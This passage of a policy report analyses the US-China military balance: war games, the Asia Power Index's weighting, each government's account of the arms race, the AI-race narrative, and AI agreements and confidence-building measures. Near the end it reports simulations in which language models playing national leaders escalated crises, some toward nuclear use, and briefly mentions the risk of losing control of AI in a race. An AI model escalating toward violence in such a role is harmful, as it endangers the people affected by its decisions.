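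The importance of American intervention and bases in Japan is also well supported, because it follows mainly from geography. Fighters need runways within reach of Taiwan, and the few alternatives are far away. Estimates of each side's ship losses are much less reliable, because they depend on missile stocks, hit rates and the effects of jamming and cyber attacks, and governments keep the best data on all of these secret. As in the salvo model, a small error in how many missiles a ship can stop can change the result of a battle.

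The American armed forces have better data for their own games, but they keep the results secret. The Washington Times (2023) reports that analysts and organisers have said China often wins these games. This does not necessarily contradict the CSIS results, because a planner looking for weaknesses has good reason to give China favourable conditions. Losing many such games would therefore not mean that the United States would probably lose a war.

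### Who benefits from the results

War games can also help organisations argue for money. The Mitchell Institute, which belongs to an association that campaigns for the US Air Force and Space Force, ran a game about a war over Taiwan and concluded that under current plans the Air Force would be too small to reliably prevent an invasion by 2035. Perspectives Med's *Confrontation sino-américaine* quotes Mathieu Duchâtel, of the French think tank Institut Montaigne, as saying that American think tanks linked to defence feel a responsibility to push for the most credible posture possible. He also thought American success in 2026 against Chinese and Russian air defences in Venezuela and Iran was a worrying sign for China in the short term.

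A war game can be right even if its sponsor has a stake in the result, and the Air Force may well be too small. But a designer can get almost any result by choosing the year, the size of each force and the hit rates, so readers need to see those choices and how the result changes when they do.

The CSIS designers answer the criticism largely by publishing their rules and assumptions and playing many versions of the scenario. They also named the sponsors of each project. The Smith Richardson Foundation paid for both the invasion and blockade games, with additional support from the Diana Davis Spencer Foundation for the blockade games, according to CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025). CSIS as a whole also receives money from arms manufacturers, so separate funding for these projects reduces the conflict of interest but does not remove it.

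The results are some evidence against simple lobbying. The base scenario was more favourable to the United States than the reported results of the secret games, and the losses of carriers and other large ships weakened the case for buying more of them. But the games strongly supported buying more long-range anti-ship missiles, which arms companies would profit from selling. Other researchers can best test that conclusion by using the published rules with different numbers.

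### How the PLA measures the balance

The PLA also uses war games, partly because it has no recent war to learn from. Chinese military researchers have long tried to measure combat power by assigning values to weapons, sensors and units, then calculating whether a force could complete a mission. These calculations draw partly on Soviet methods, which compared the strength of each side to find the "correlation of forces".

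The PLA's ideas about system destruction make the calculation harder. If ten missile units all depend on the same two radars, losing both radars would be only a small reduction in a simple count of equipment, but the units might no longer be able to find a target. A simulation can represent that dependence, although the PLA first has to know how the American network works and how quickly its operators could find a substitute.

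Exercises with real troops test some of these assumptions. In Chinese exercises the PLA's side is red and the enemy is blue, the reverse of the American convention. The PLA keeps "blue forces" that study foreign armies and imitate their methods. The best known trains at Zhurihe in Inner Mongolia, and Chinese media reported that it won six of seven mock battles in 2014. The red side's defeats suggested that at least some exercises were more than a display for visiting leaders. But a blue force can only imitate what the PLA knows about American units, and exercises on the grassland cannot reproduce a battle against submarines and carriers.

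The PLA wants AI to provide a more demanding opponent in war games. In 2017 a program from the Chinese Academy of Sciences beat human players seven games to one in a Chinese war-gaming contest. In 2024 researchers at the PLA's National Defence University described an "AI commander" that could stand in for a senior officer in large simulations. A university team in Xi'an, which wants to examine far more possibilities than human staff could, says DeepSeek helped it assess 10,000 battle scenarios in 48 seconds.

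More runs of a simulation can reveal rare outcomes and weak points in a plan, but they cannot correct a mistake shared by every run. If the simulation gives an American destroyer too few interceptors, the ship will sink too easily in all 10,000 scenarios. A program that trains against the simulation may learn to exploit the mistake. The PLA's shortage of wartime data therefore limits its war games as well as its combat software, and false reports from its own units could make its forces look stronger in the games than they are.

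### The Asia Power Index

Unlike a war game, an index doesn't need a scenario. The Lowy Institute's Asia Power Index ranks 27 countries and territories by their ability to influence other states and events. It groups 131 indicators into eight measures, including economic strength, military capability and diplomatic influence. According to the institute's *What is Power?*, each country's score is based on its position between the worst and best performers. If, hypothetically, the best performer had 400 launchers and the worst had none, a country with 100 would score 25. If the leader then bought another 100, that country's score would fall to 20, even though it still had 100 launchers.

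In the latest edition, released on 22 November 2026, the United States scores 78.9 out of 100 and China 73.6. *China closes military gap with US, reshaping balance of power in Asia* (Ng, 2026) reports that the gap of 5.3 points is the smallest since the index began in 2018, down from 6.7 in 2025. This is the gap in overall power, although the article's title refers to a military gap. The gap in military capability alone is still 15.3 points, with the United States at 87.4 and China at 72.1, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik (2026). The military gap is three points smaller than in 2025.

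The war with Iran reduced the American military lead in the index because it used up weapons and drew forces to the Middle East, according to *China narrows US lead in Asia power index* (Shen, 2026). The Taiwanese news site Newtalk (2026) lists land-based missiles among China's advantages, and aircraft carriers, air power and military transport among America's. Military capability makes up only 17.5 per cent of the total score, so the three-point change narrowed the overall gap by about half a point. A six-point fall in the American score for diplomatic influence, weighted at 10 per cent, narrowed it by slightly more.

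### How far the ranking depends on the weights

The *Asia Power Index 2025 Key Findings Report* (Patton and Sato, 2025) gives all eight scores and their weights, so readers can recalculate the ranking. The last column below shows the gap in each measure multiplied by its weight.

| Measure, 2025 | Weight | United States | China | Points added to the US lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic capability | 17.5% | 87.8 | 86.0 | 0.3 |
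| Military capability | 17.5% | 88.9 | 70.6 | 3.2 |
| Resilience | 10% | 84.3 | 70.0 | 1.4 |
| Future resources | 10% | 77.3 | 73.8 | 0.4 |
| Economic relationships | 15% | 56.8 | 95.6 | −5.8 |
| Defence networks | 10% | 81.4 | 18.9 | 6.3 |
| Diplomatic influence | 10% | 82.7 | 97.7 | −1.5 |
| Cultural influence | 10% | 84.2 | 58.7 | 2.6 |
| Overall | 100% | 80.4 | 73.7 | 6.7 |

The columns do not add up exactly because of rounding. Defence networks, which include alliances, joint exercises and arms sales, account for almost all of the American lead. Without that measure, and with the other weights increased in proportion, the lead would shrink from 6.7 points to about 0.6. If seven percentage points of weight moved from defence networks to economic relationships, China would come first.

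The United States' lead would instead grow to about 9 points if all eight measures had equal weight, or if the military measure counted twice as much. The Lowy Institute, whose website lets users try their own weights, says its sensitivity tests found that the data matter more than the weights. That may well be true of the ranking as a whole, where third-placed India is more than 30 points behind China, but it is only partly true of the top two, whose order depends heavily on how much American alliances count. The smaller gap in 2026 probably makes their order even more sensitive to the weights.

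Some measures within the military score have very small weights. Land-based missile launchers make up 0.87 per cent of the overall index and cyber capabilities 0.44 per cent, according to the Lowy Institute's *Signature capabilities*. Even if China had the top score for launchers and the United States had zero, the overall gap would change by less than one point. But in a war over Taiwan, China's launchers could close the main American air bases.

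The ability to deploy quickly and keep fighting in an Asian war is more relevant to a military planner in the Pacific. The Lowy Institute's *Asian military posture* gives it a weight of 1.75 per cent. China overtook the United States on this measure in the 2024 edition and remained ahead in 2025. Much of the American military lead therefore comes from forces and spending that the United States needs for the whole world.

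The military score has no separate indicator for AI. AI could raise a country's score indirectly if the experts Lowy surveys think it has improved that country's weapons or command, but their answers would not show how much of the improvement came from AI.

### The Military Balance

*The Military Balance*, a yearly reference work from IISS, lists each country's personnel, units, major equipment and defence spending, but gives no overall score. Readers can combine the figures to suit a particular question. For a blockade, they might count submarines, patrol ships and mines, and leave out tanks.

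The approach avoids arbitrary weights, but the counts still require IISS to judge which ships belong in the same category and to estimate figures that governments keep secret.

Lowy Institute's *Military capability* lists IISS's *The Military Balance* and SIPRI's spending data among its sources, so the index is not independent of them. If IISS missed a group of Chinese launchers, Lowy's score could repeat the mistake, and a war game that took its starting forces from IISS would too.

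## How Washington and Beijing see the race, and their talks on limits

The American and Chinese governments each say that they are arming to prevent a war and that the other is making one more likely. Presidents Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026 and promised closer contact on AI. Some of those promises are known only from officials' spoken accounts, and none limits how many weapons or AI systems either country can build.

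### Washington's account

The preface to the Department of War's *Report to Congress on Military and Security Developments* (2025) is conciliatory. It says relations with China are stronger than they have been for many years and states, "We do not seek to strangle, dominate, or humiliate China." It describes the US aim as only to stop any country in the Indo-Pacific from dominating the United States or its allies, and it promises more contact with the PLA.

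The executive summary is much harsher. In it, the Pentagon says China's "historic military buildup" has made the American homeland increasingly vulnerable. It also says that China wants to displace the United States as the world's most powerful nation, and that the PLA measures itself against a "strong enemy", meaning the United States.

The two passages are consistent, because a government can want peace and still fear a rival's weapons. But the Pentagon's policy is to be so strong that nobody even considers attacking, which requires forces that Chinese planners will also see as a threat.

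Indo-Pacific Command, which went back to its old name, US Pacific Command, in June 2026, uses sharper language. In his April report to Congress, Paparo wrote of "an increasing risk of confrontation and crisis", according to ThePrint's *US Pacific Command seeks $122 bn, warns of rising threat of war* (2026), a summary of a Washington Times article. He asked for at least $122 billion for fiscal year 2027, including $67.4 billion for new missiles and $18 billion to counter the systems the PLA uses to control its forces. He called this the minimum needed to deter China, and to win if deterrence failed.

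Paparo and the Trump administration describe the danger differently partly because they have different jobs. US law requires the commander to give Congress his own assessment of what the region needs. Paparo wrote his while Congress was considering the 2027 budget, so he had a reason to stress the danger when asking for money. The administration was preparing for a summit in Beijing at the time, and the president had a reason to play down the danger because he wanted a trade deal.

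### The 2027 date

Xi set 2027, the PLA's centenary, as a target for modernising the force. Adams describes the date as part of a three-step plan from 2021, with further targets for 2035 and 2049, by which time the PLA should be a "world class military". Public Chinese descriptions of the 2027 goal do not mention an attack on Taiwan.

The Pentagon gives a much more specific account, reporting that by 2027 the PLA must be able to achieve "strategic decisive victory" over Taiwan, counterbalance the United States in nuclear and other strategic weapons, and deter and control other countries in the region. It infers from this that China expects to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027.

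Forecasting war in 2027 from Xi's target requires three further assumptions: that the target includes the ability to take Taiwan, that the PLA will meet it, and that Xi will then decide to attack. The first is plausible, because Taiwan is the PLA's main mission, but the evidence for it comes from US agencies. The purges and the PLA's trouble with joint operations cast some doubt on the second. The third depends on a decision that Xi may not have made. American officials said he told President Joe Biden in November 2023 that he had no plans for military action in 2027 or 2035, but he would have had reason to say this whether or not it was true.

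US intelligence softened the Pentagon's older projections in early 2026, Mint reported, moving away from the third assumption. Paparo's use of the date in April is consistent with this, because he gave it as a target for readiness. Planning American purchases around the date is reasonable, even though the date is a poor forecast of when a war would start.

### Beijing's account

The Chinese government's May 2025 white paper, *China's National Security in the New Era*, presented China's military policy as defensive. It blamed "certain countries", plainly meaning the United States, for strengthening alliances in the Asia-Pacific and deploying intermediate-range missiles there. Chinese diplomats have since made the same complaint about the American Typhon launchers in Japan.

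In November 2025 Beijing published a second white paper, on arms control, in which it repeated its promise never to use nuclear weapons first and denied taking part in a nuclear arms race. By the Pentagon's estimates, China's nuclear stockpile roughly tripled between 2020 and 2024, so the denial depends on a narrow definition of an arms race. Beijing argues that it keeps only the minimum its security requires and does not try to match other countries' arsenals. Its stockpile is still far smaller than the American one.

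In March 2023 Xi himself said that Western countries led by the United States were containing, encircling and suppressing China. In November 2024 he told Biden that "small yard, high fences" was no way for a major country to behave, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI and nuclear* (2024). American officials had used this phrase to describe strict export controls on a small number of technologies, including advanced chips.

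The newest chip rule, on rented computing power, came out three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing called such measures new sources of friction and said the United States should take concrete steps to undo the damage. Global Times is a state newspaper, so the article is better evidence of what Beijing wants readers to hear than of what Chinese scholars say in private.

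Chinese commentators said the Trump administration had asked for AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, Asia Times reported. China had just formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai. The commentators expected more American controls, which they thought would only push Chinese companies to become self-sufficient. But academics at Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising.

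At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi endorsed a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compares the two governments' summaries and finds that they meant different things by the phrase. Washington presented a set of practical deals, while Beijing presented a doctrine for the whole relationship. Wu Xinbo, a scholar at Fudan, told Global Times that the American handling of Taiwan "bears directly on strategic stability". Beijing could therefore treat a new arms sale to Taiwan as a breach of the understanding, even though Washington would not think the understanding forbids it.

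American agencies report much the same Chinese complaints about containment. They also make claims about Chinese thinking that have no public Chinese source.

| Claim about Chinese thinking | Public Chinese source | American source |
|---|---|---|
| The United States is trying to contain China | Xi's remarks in March 2023 | Pentagon and DIA |
| American missiles in Asia raise tensions | White paper of May 2025, foreign ministry | Pentagon |
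| The PLA has a modernisation goal for 2027 | Official statements of the goal | Pentagon and DIA |
| The PLA must be able to win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027 | None | Pentagon |
| China wants to displace the United States as the most powerful nation | None | Pentagon |
| Beijing uses military talks to reward or punish Washington | None | Pentagon |

The last three claims may still be right, since the agencies have secret intelligence. Some public evidence also supports the claim about military talks. In late 2024, for example, the PLA turned down a meeting with the US defence secretary and a call from the most senior American officer. But outsiders cannot check most of the evidence, and the Pentagon benefits when Congress takes the threat seriously.

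### A spiral of fear

If the security dilemma is the main cause of the build-up, convincing reassurance should slow both sides down. Official accounts fit this explanation fairly well. Chinese officials cite American launchers, alliances and arms sales to Taiwan, while the Pentagon cites Chinese missiles that can reach American bases.

Relations improved during 2026, which partly tested the idea that fear is the only cause of the arms race. Neither government has announced a cut in its military plans since the May summit, and the United States tightened its chip controls days before the Shenzhen meeting. This is weak evidence against the idea, because both governments had proposed their 2026 or 2027 military budgets before the summit and friendly statements are easy to make. A better test would be a step that is hard to fake, such as withdrawing Typhon from the Philippines or moving a Chinese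 missile brigade out of range of Taiwan.

### Chinese aims in the region

China may instead be arming to change the region, whatever the United States does. Beijing openly wants unification with Taiwan and refuses to rule out force, so on Taiwan this explanation does not depend on American intelligence. The Pentagon says China also calls its claims in the South China Sea, the Japanese-controlled Senkaku Islands and the Indian state of Arunachal Pradesh "core interests", meaning issues on which it will not compromise.

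Beijing replies that it is defending its own territory. Whether or not that claim is right, unification would end the self-government Taiwan has had since 1949, so Taiwan and its supporters have reason to arm against it.

The Pentagon thinks China has moved from deterring Taiwan from declaring independence to trying to force it to unify. It partly bases this on the Chinese government's annual work report for 2025, which left out the phrase "peaceful unification". But by the Pentagon's own count, only one work report in five years had included the phrase, so its absence in 2025 is weak evidence of a recent change. China's Taiwan Affairs Office later said peaceful unification was still the basic policy. The large exercises around the island are stronger evidence, because they cost money and let the PLA practise a blockade.

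Both explanations can be partly true. If so, American reassurance might slow some Chinese programmes, such as the nuclear expansion, but do little to slow those the PLA needs for an invasion.

### Who gains from talk of an AI race

Some scholars think that people who profit from the idea of a race have exaggerated it, at least in AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) discusses the claim that China is racing the United States to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. It cites the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that this claim comes almost entirely from people and organisations linked to the United States. Technology companies do much of the lobbying. Some probably believe what they say, while others may be inflating the threat.

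*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) shows how companies and politicians use the story of a race with China to argue against safety rules. In March 2025 OpenAI warned the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". That May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on states regulating AI. Supporters said the country needed it to avoid losing the AI arms race, but it did not become law. Abiri argues that weaker rules would not give the United States a lasting lead, because the performance gap between American and Chinese systems had shrunk from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months.

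China's foreign ministry similarly accused the Pentagon of distorting China's defence policy in its 2025 report to give the United States a pretext for keeping its military supremacy.

A warning can be accurate even when the people giving it benefit from it. The argument that threats are exaggerated is weakest for ships and missile silos, which independent researchers can count in commercial satellite images. It is stronger for AI, because outsiders have few ways to check a company's claims when it describes a rival's progress in alarming terms.

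### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it wants to reach superintelligence first. They also see much less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race. The United States has not raced consistently either, since it loosened its export controls to allow some sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China.

They worry that belief in a race could start one, because China may feel it has to join. American leaders have given it some reason to feel that way. After the Shenzhen talks, Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general, so he may not have meant a machine more capable than people, but a Chinese official could not be sure of that.

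Public behaviour is limited evidence because a government could run a secret programme, although the data centres for training the largest models would be hard to hide. Some Chinese companies also talk openly about the goal of artificial superintelligence, which Eddie Wu of Alibaba described in September 2025 as the ultimate aim of AI development. One company's ambition is not state policy, though the same is true of American companies.

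China's restraint could also result from its chip shortage. A country with far less computing power than its rival has good reason to put AI into factories and weapons instead of trying to build the most powerful model. If Chinese chipmakers catch up, Beijing's priorities could change.

There is good evidence that China is competing in military AI, but much less that it is racing to build a superhuman system. Military competition does not require superintelligence, and many of the PLA's requests to suppliers are for modest tools such as image recognition.

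Some Americans argue that the United States should race even if China is not doing so. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that a healthy lead would give the country time to make superintelligence safe and a strong position from which to negotiate rules. Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan assumes China would not attack first and that Washington would use its lead for safety. They also think a race makes it more likely that people lose control of AI. The size of the lead matters too, because a long pause for safety work would use up the whole advantage if the best American models are only a few months ahead.

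### What the two governments have agreed

Biden and Xi made the clearest commitment at their last meeting, in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China had never said this before, according to KIOS. The Chinese government's written summary of the meeting repeated the White House's position, according to Báo Gia Lai's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí duy trì sự kiểm*.

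The statement covers only the decision to use the weapons. Either country could still use AI to analyse satellite warnings of an attack, and a false warning could mislead a president who had full control of the decision. The statement also gives neither side a way to check what the other does.

The next written commitments came after Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which are almost identical. The governments agreed to hold a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The main difference is that the White House wrote "SI" and China wrote "AI". China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, but did not adopt it.

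The two presidents sounded further apart in their remarks than in their documents. Before the summit, Trump said of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is". Xi called for keeping its development "always under human control", according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, gave more detail on the plans on 10 November. He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and to warn each other directly about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, the public statements still gave no details on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

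Separately, the American and Chinese armed forces agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Defence officials from both countries discussed it in Washington on 2 and 3 November, but the Pentagon gave no details of any agreement, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*.

The day after the Shenzhen talks of 19 November, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Trump mentioned "joint guardrails" but did not describe them. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports an agreement to draw up an action plan for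 strategic stability. In the Chinese account, Xi again said that AI should always remain under human control, a general principle rather than a rule for armed forces.

Bessent also described the agreement in two ways, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human. If an officer ordered an attack by 200 drones that then chose their own targets, it would violate the broader version but not the narrower one.

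TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance. The two governments would also have to define a major action and decide how much human involvement to require. American staff and a commander took part in the process that led to the strike on the school in Minab, so a rule that only requires human involvement would not have prevented it.

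| Date | Commitment | Record | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments, in writing | Any means of checking |
| September 2026 | Dialogue on AI risks and benefits | Both governments, in writing | Any duty beyond exchanging views |
| September 2026 | Channel for AI incidents | Both governments, in writing | Published rules for sending and answering alerts |
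| September 2026 | Memorandum on military crisis communication | China's written statement | A published text |
| November 2026 | Humans involved in major military actions that use AI | American officials' spoken accounts | A written text and definitions |

### Why battleships were easier to limit

Rival powers have agreed to limit an arms race in the Pacific before. In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty to stop an expensive competition in battleships. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each, Japan three-fifths of that (315,000 tons), and France and Italy 175,000 tons each. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches.

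These ratios were workable because the governments agreed on what to count. The treaty defined a ship's "standard displacement" as its weight when fully crewed and armed but without fuel. It provided for no inspectors, but a battleship took years to build in a yard that foreign diplomats and journalists could watch, so a rival would probably notice an extra one long before it was ready to fight.

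Japan accepted a smaller fleet partly because the treaty also barred new fortifications on many Pacific islands, including Guam, the Philippines and Taiwan, which Japan then ruled. The limits slowed battleship building for more than a decade. But the navies turned to cruisers, which the treaty limited in size but not in number, and some Japanese and Italian cruisers exceeded the size limit. Japan left the treaty at the end of 1936.

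Later agreements also relied on things that inspectors could measure. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give an example from the INF Treaty. Two Soviet missiles looked the same from outside, but the treaty banned only one of them, the SS-20. Experts developed an instrument that told the two apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads.

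No comparable instrument exists for AI. An inspector could copy every number in a model and still not know what it would do in a war. Researchers are studying how models work internally, but Fujimoto and Benz say the current methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. Private companies also do most of the development and improve their models so quickly that the technology could change before diplomats finished negotiating.

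Computing power is the closest equivalent to tonnage. Chips are physical objects, and satellites can find large data centres, but published estimates of China's total in 2026 differed by a factor of about two, partly because some chips are smuggled or rented. A treaty would need a much more reliable count. Limiting computing power would also affect hospitals, banks and shops that use the same chips, whereas a limit on battleships affected only navies and their suppliers.

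A fixed ratio of chips would also give a less lasting advantage than a fixed ratio of battleships. A navy with three-fifths of its rival's battleships stays at three-fifths for as long as the treaty lasts. The Institute for Progress converts leads in computing power into months, and at its rate the treaty's five-to-three ratio would put the leader only about two and a half months ahead. That lead would last longer if a cap slowed progress for both sides, but the country with fewer chips could still eventually build the same model. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to let people develop very advanced AI on widely available hardware in the long run, which a limit on large data centres would not stop.

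### What confidence-building measures could do

Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for arms control in AI and suggest confidence-building measures instead. These reduce the risk of war through openness and cooperation, without limiting what either side can have. In 1972, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for warships that met at sea. The agreement removed no ships, but it gave captains a shared way to avoid collisions and officials a regular forum for complaints.

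An incident channel could do something similar for software. Suppose a Chinese drone ship rams an American destroyer near Taiwan because its navigation system has failed. If the PLA reports the fault within minutes, the American commander has a reason to wait before firing. Either side could also use the channel to ask questions. When AI-produced intelligence wrongly linked the Chinese cargo ship to nuclear weapons, a quick call to Beijing might have prompted the Americans to recheck their intelligence, though it would not have settled the matter, since China could have lied.

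Sharing test methods could help Washington and Beijing find dangerous faults in their AI systems. Fujimoto and Benz describe experiments in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All of them escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. The two governments could agree on a set of crisis scenarios, run them on their own systems and compare the results without handing over the models. Neither could verify the other's results, but each could still use the scenarios to look for problems in its own systems.

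Washington and Beijing could also agree on definitions. In June 2024 the Pentagon and the PLA held the first meeting of a working group on military terms and translations. A similar group could define "human involvement" and "major military action", which would make the understanding that Bessent described much more useful.

All of these measures depend on both sides using them under pressure, and the two countries have a poor record of doing so. Beijing suspended a hotline with the United States in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In November 2023 the two countries agreed to restore it, but UA.News reports that they rarely used it. China could close an AI channel in the same way in a crisis over Taiwan, when both sides would need it most. A government could also blame a software fault for an attack it had ordered.

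A failed hotline would do less damage than a broken treaty, because neither side would have given up any weapons to get it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. American and Chinese officers could write such scenarios together before a crisis, and decide whom to call and what evidence would persuade each side that an attack was an accident.
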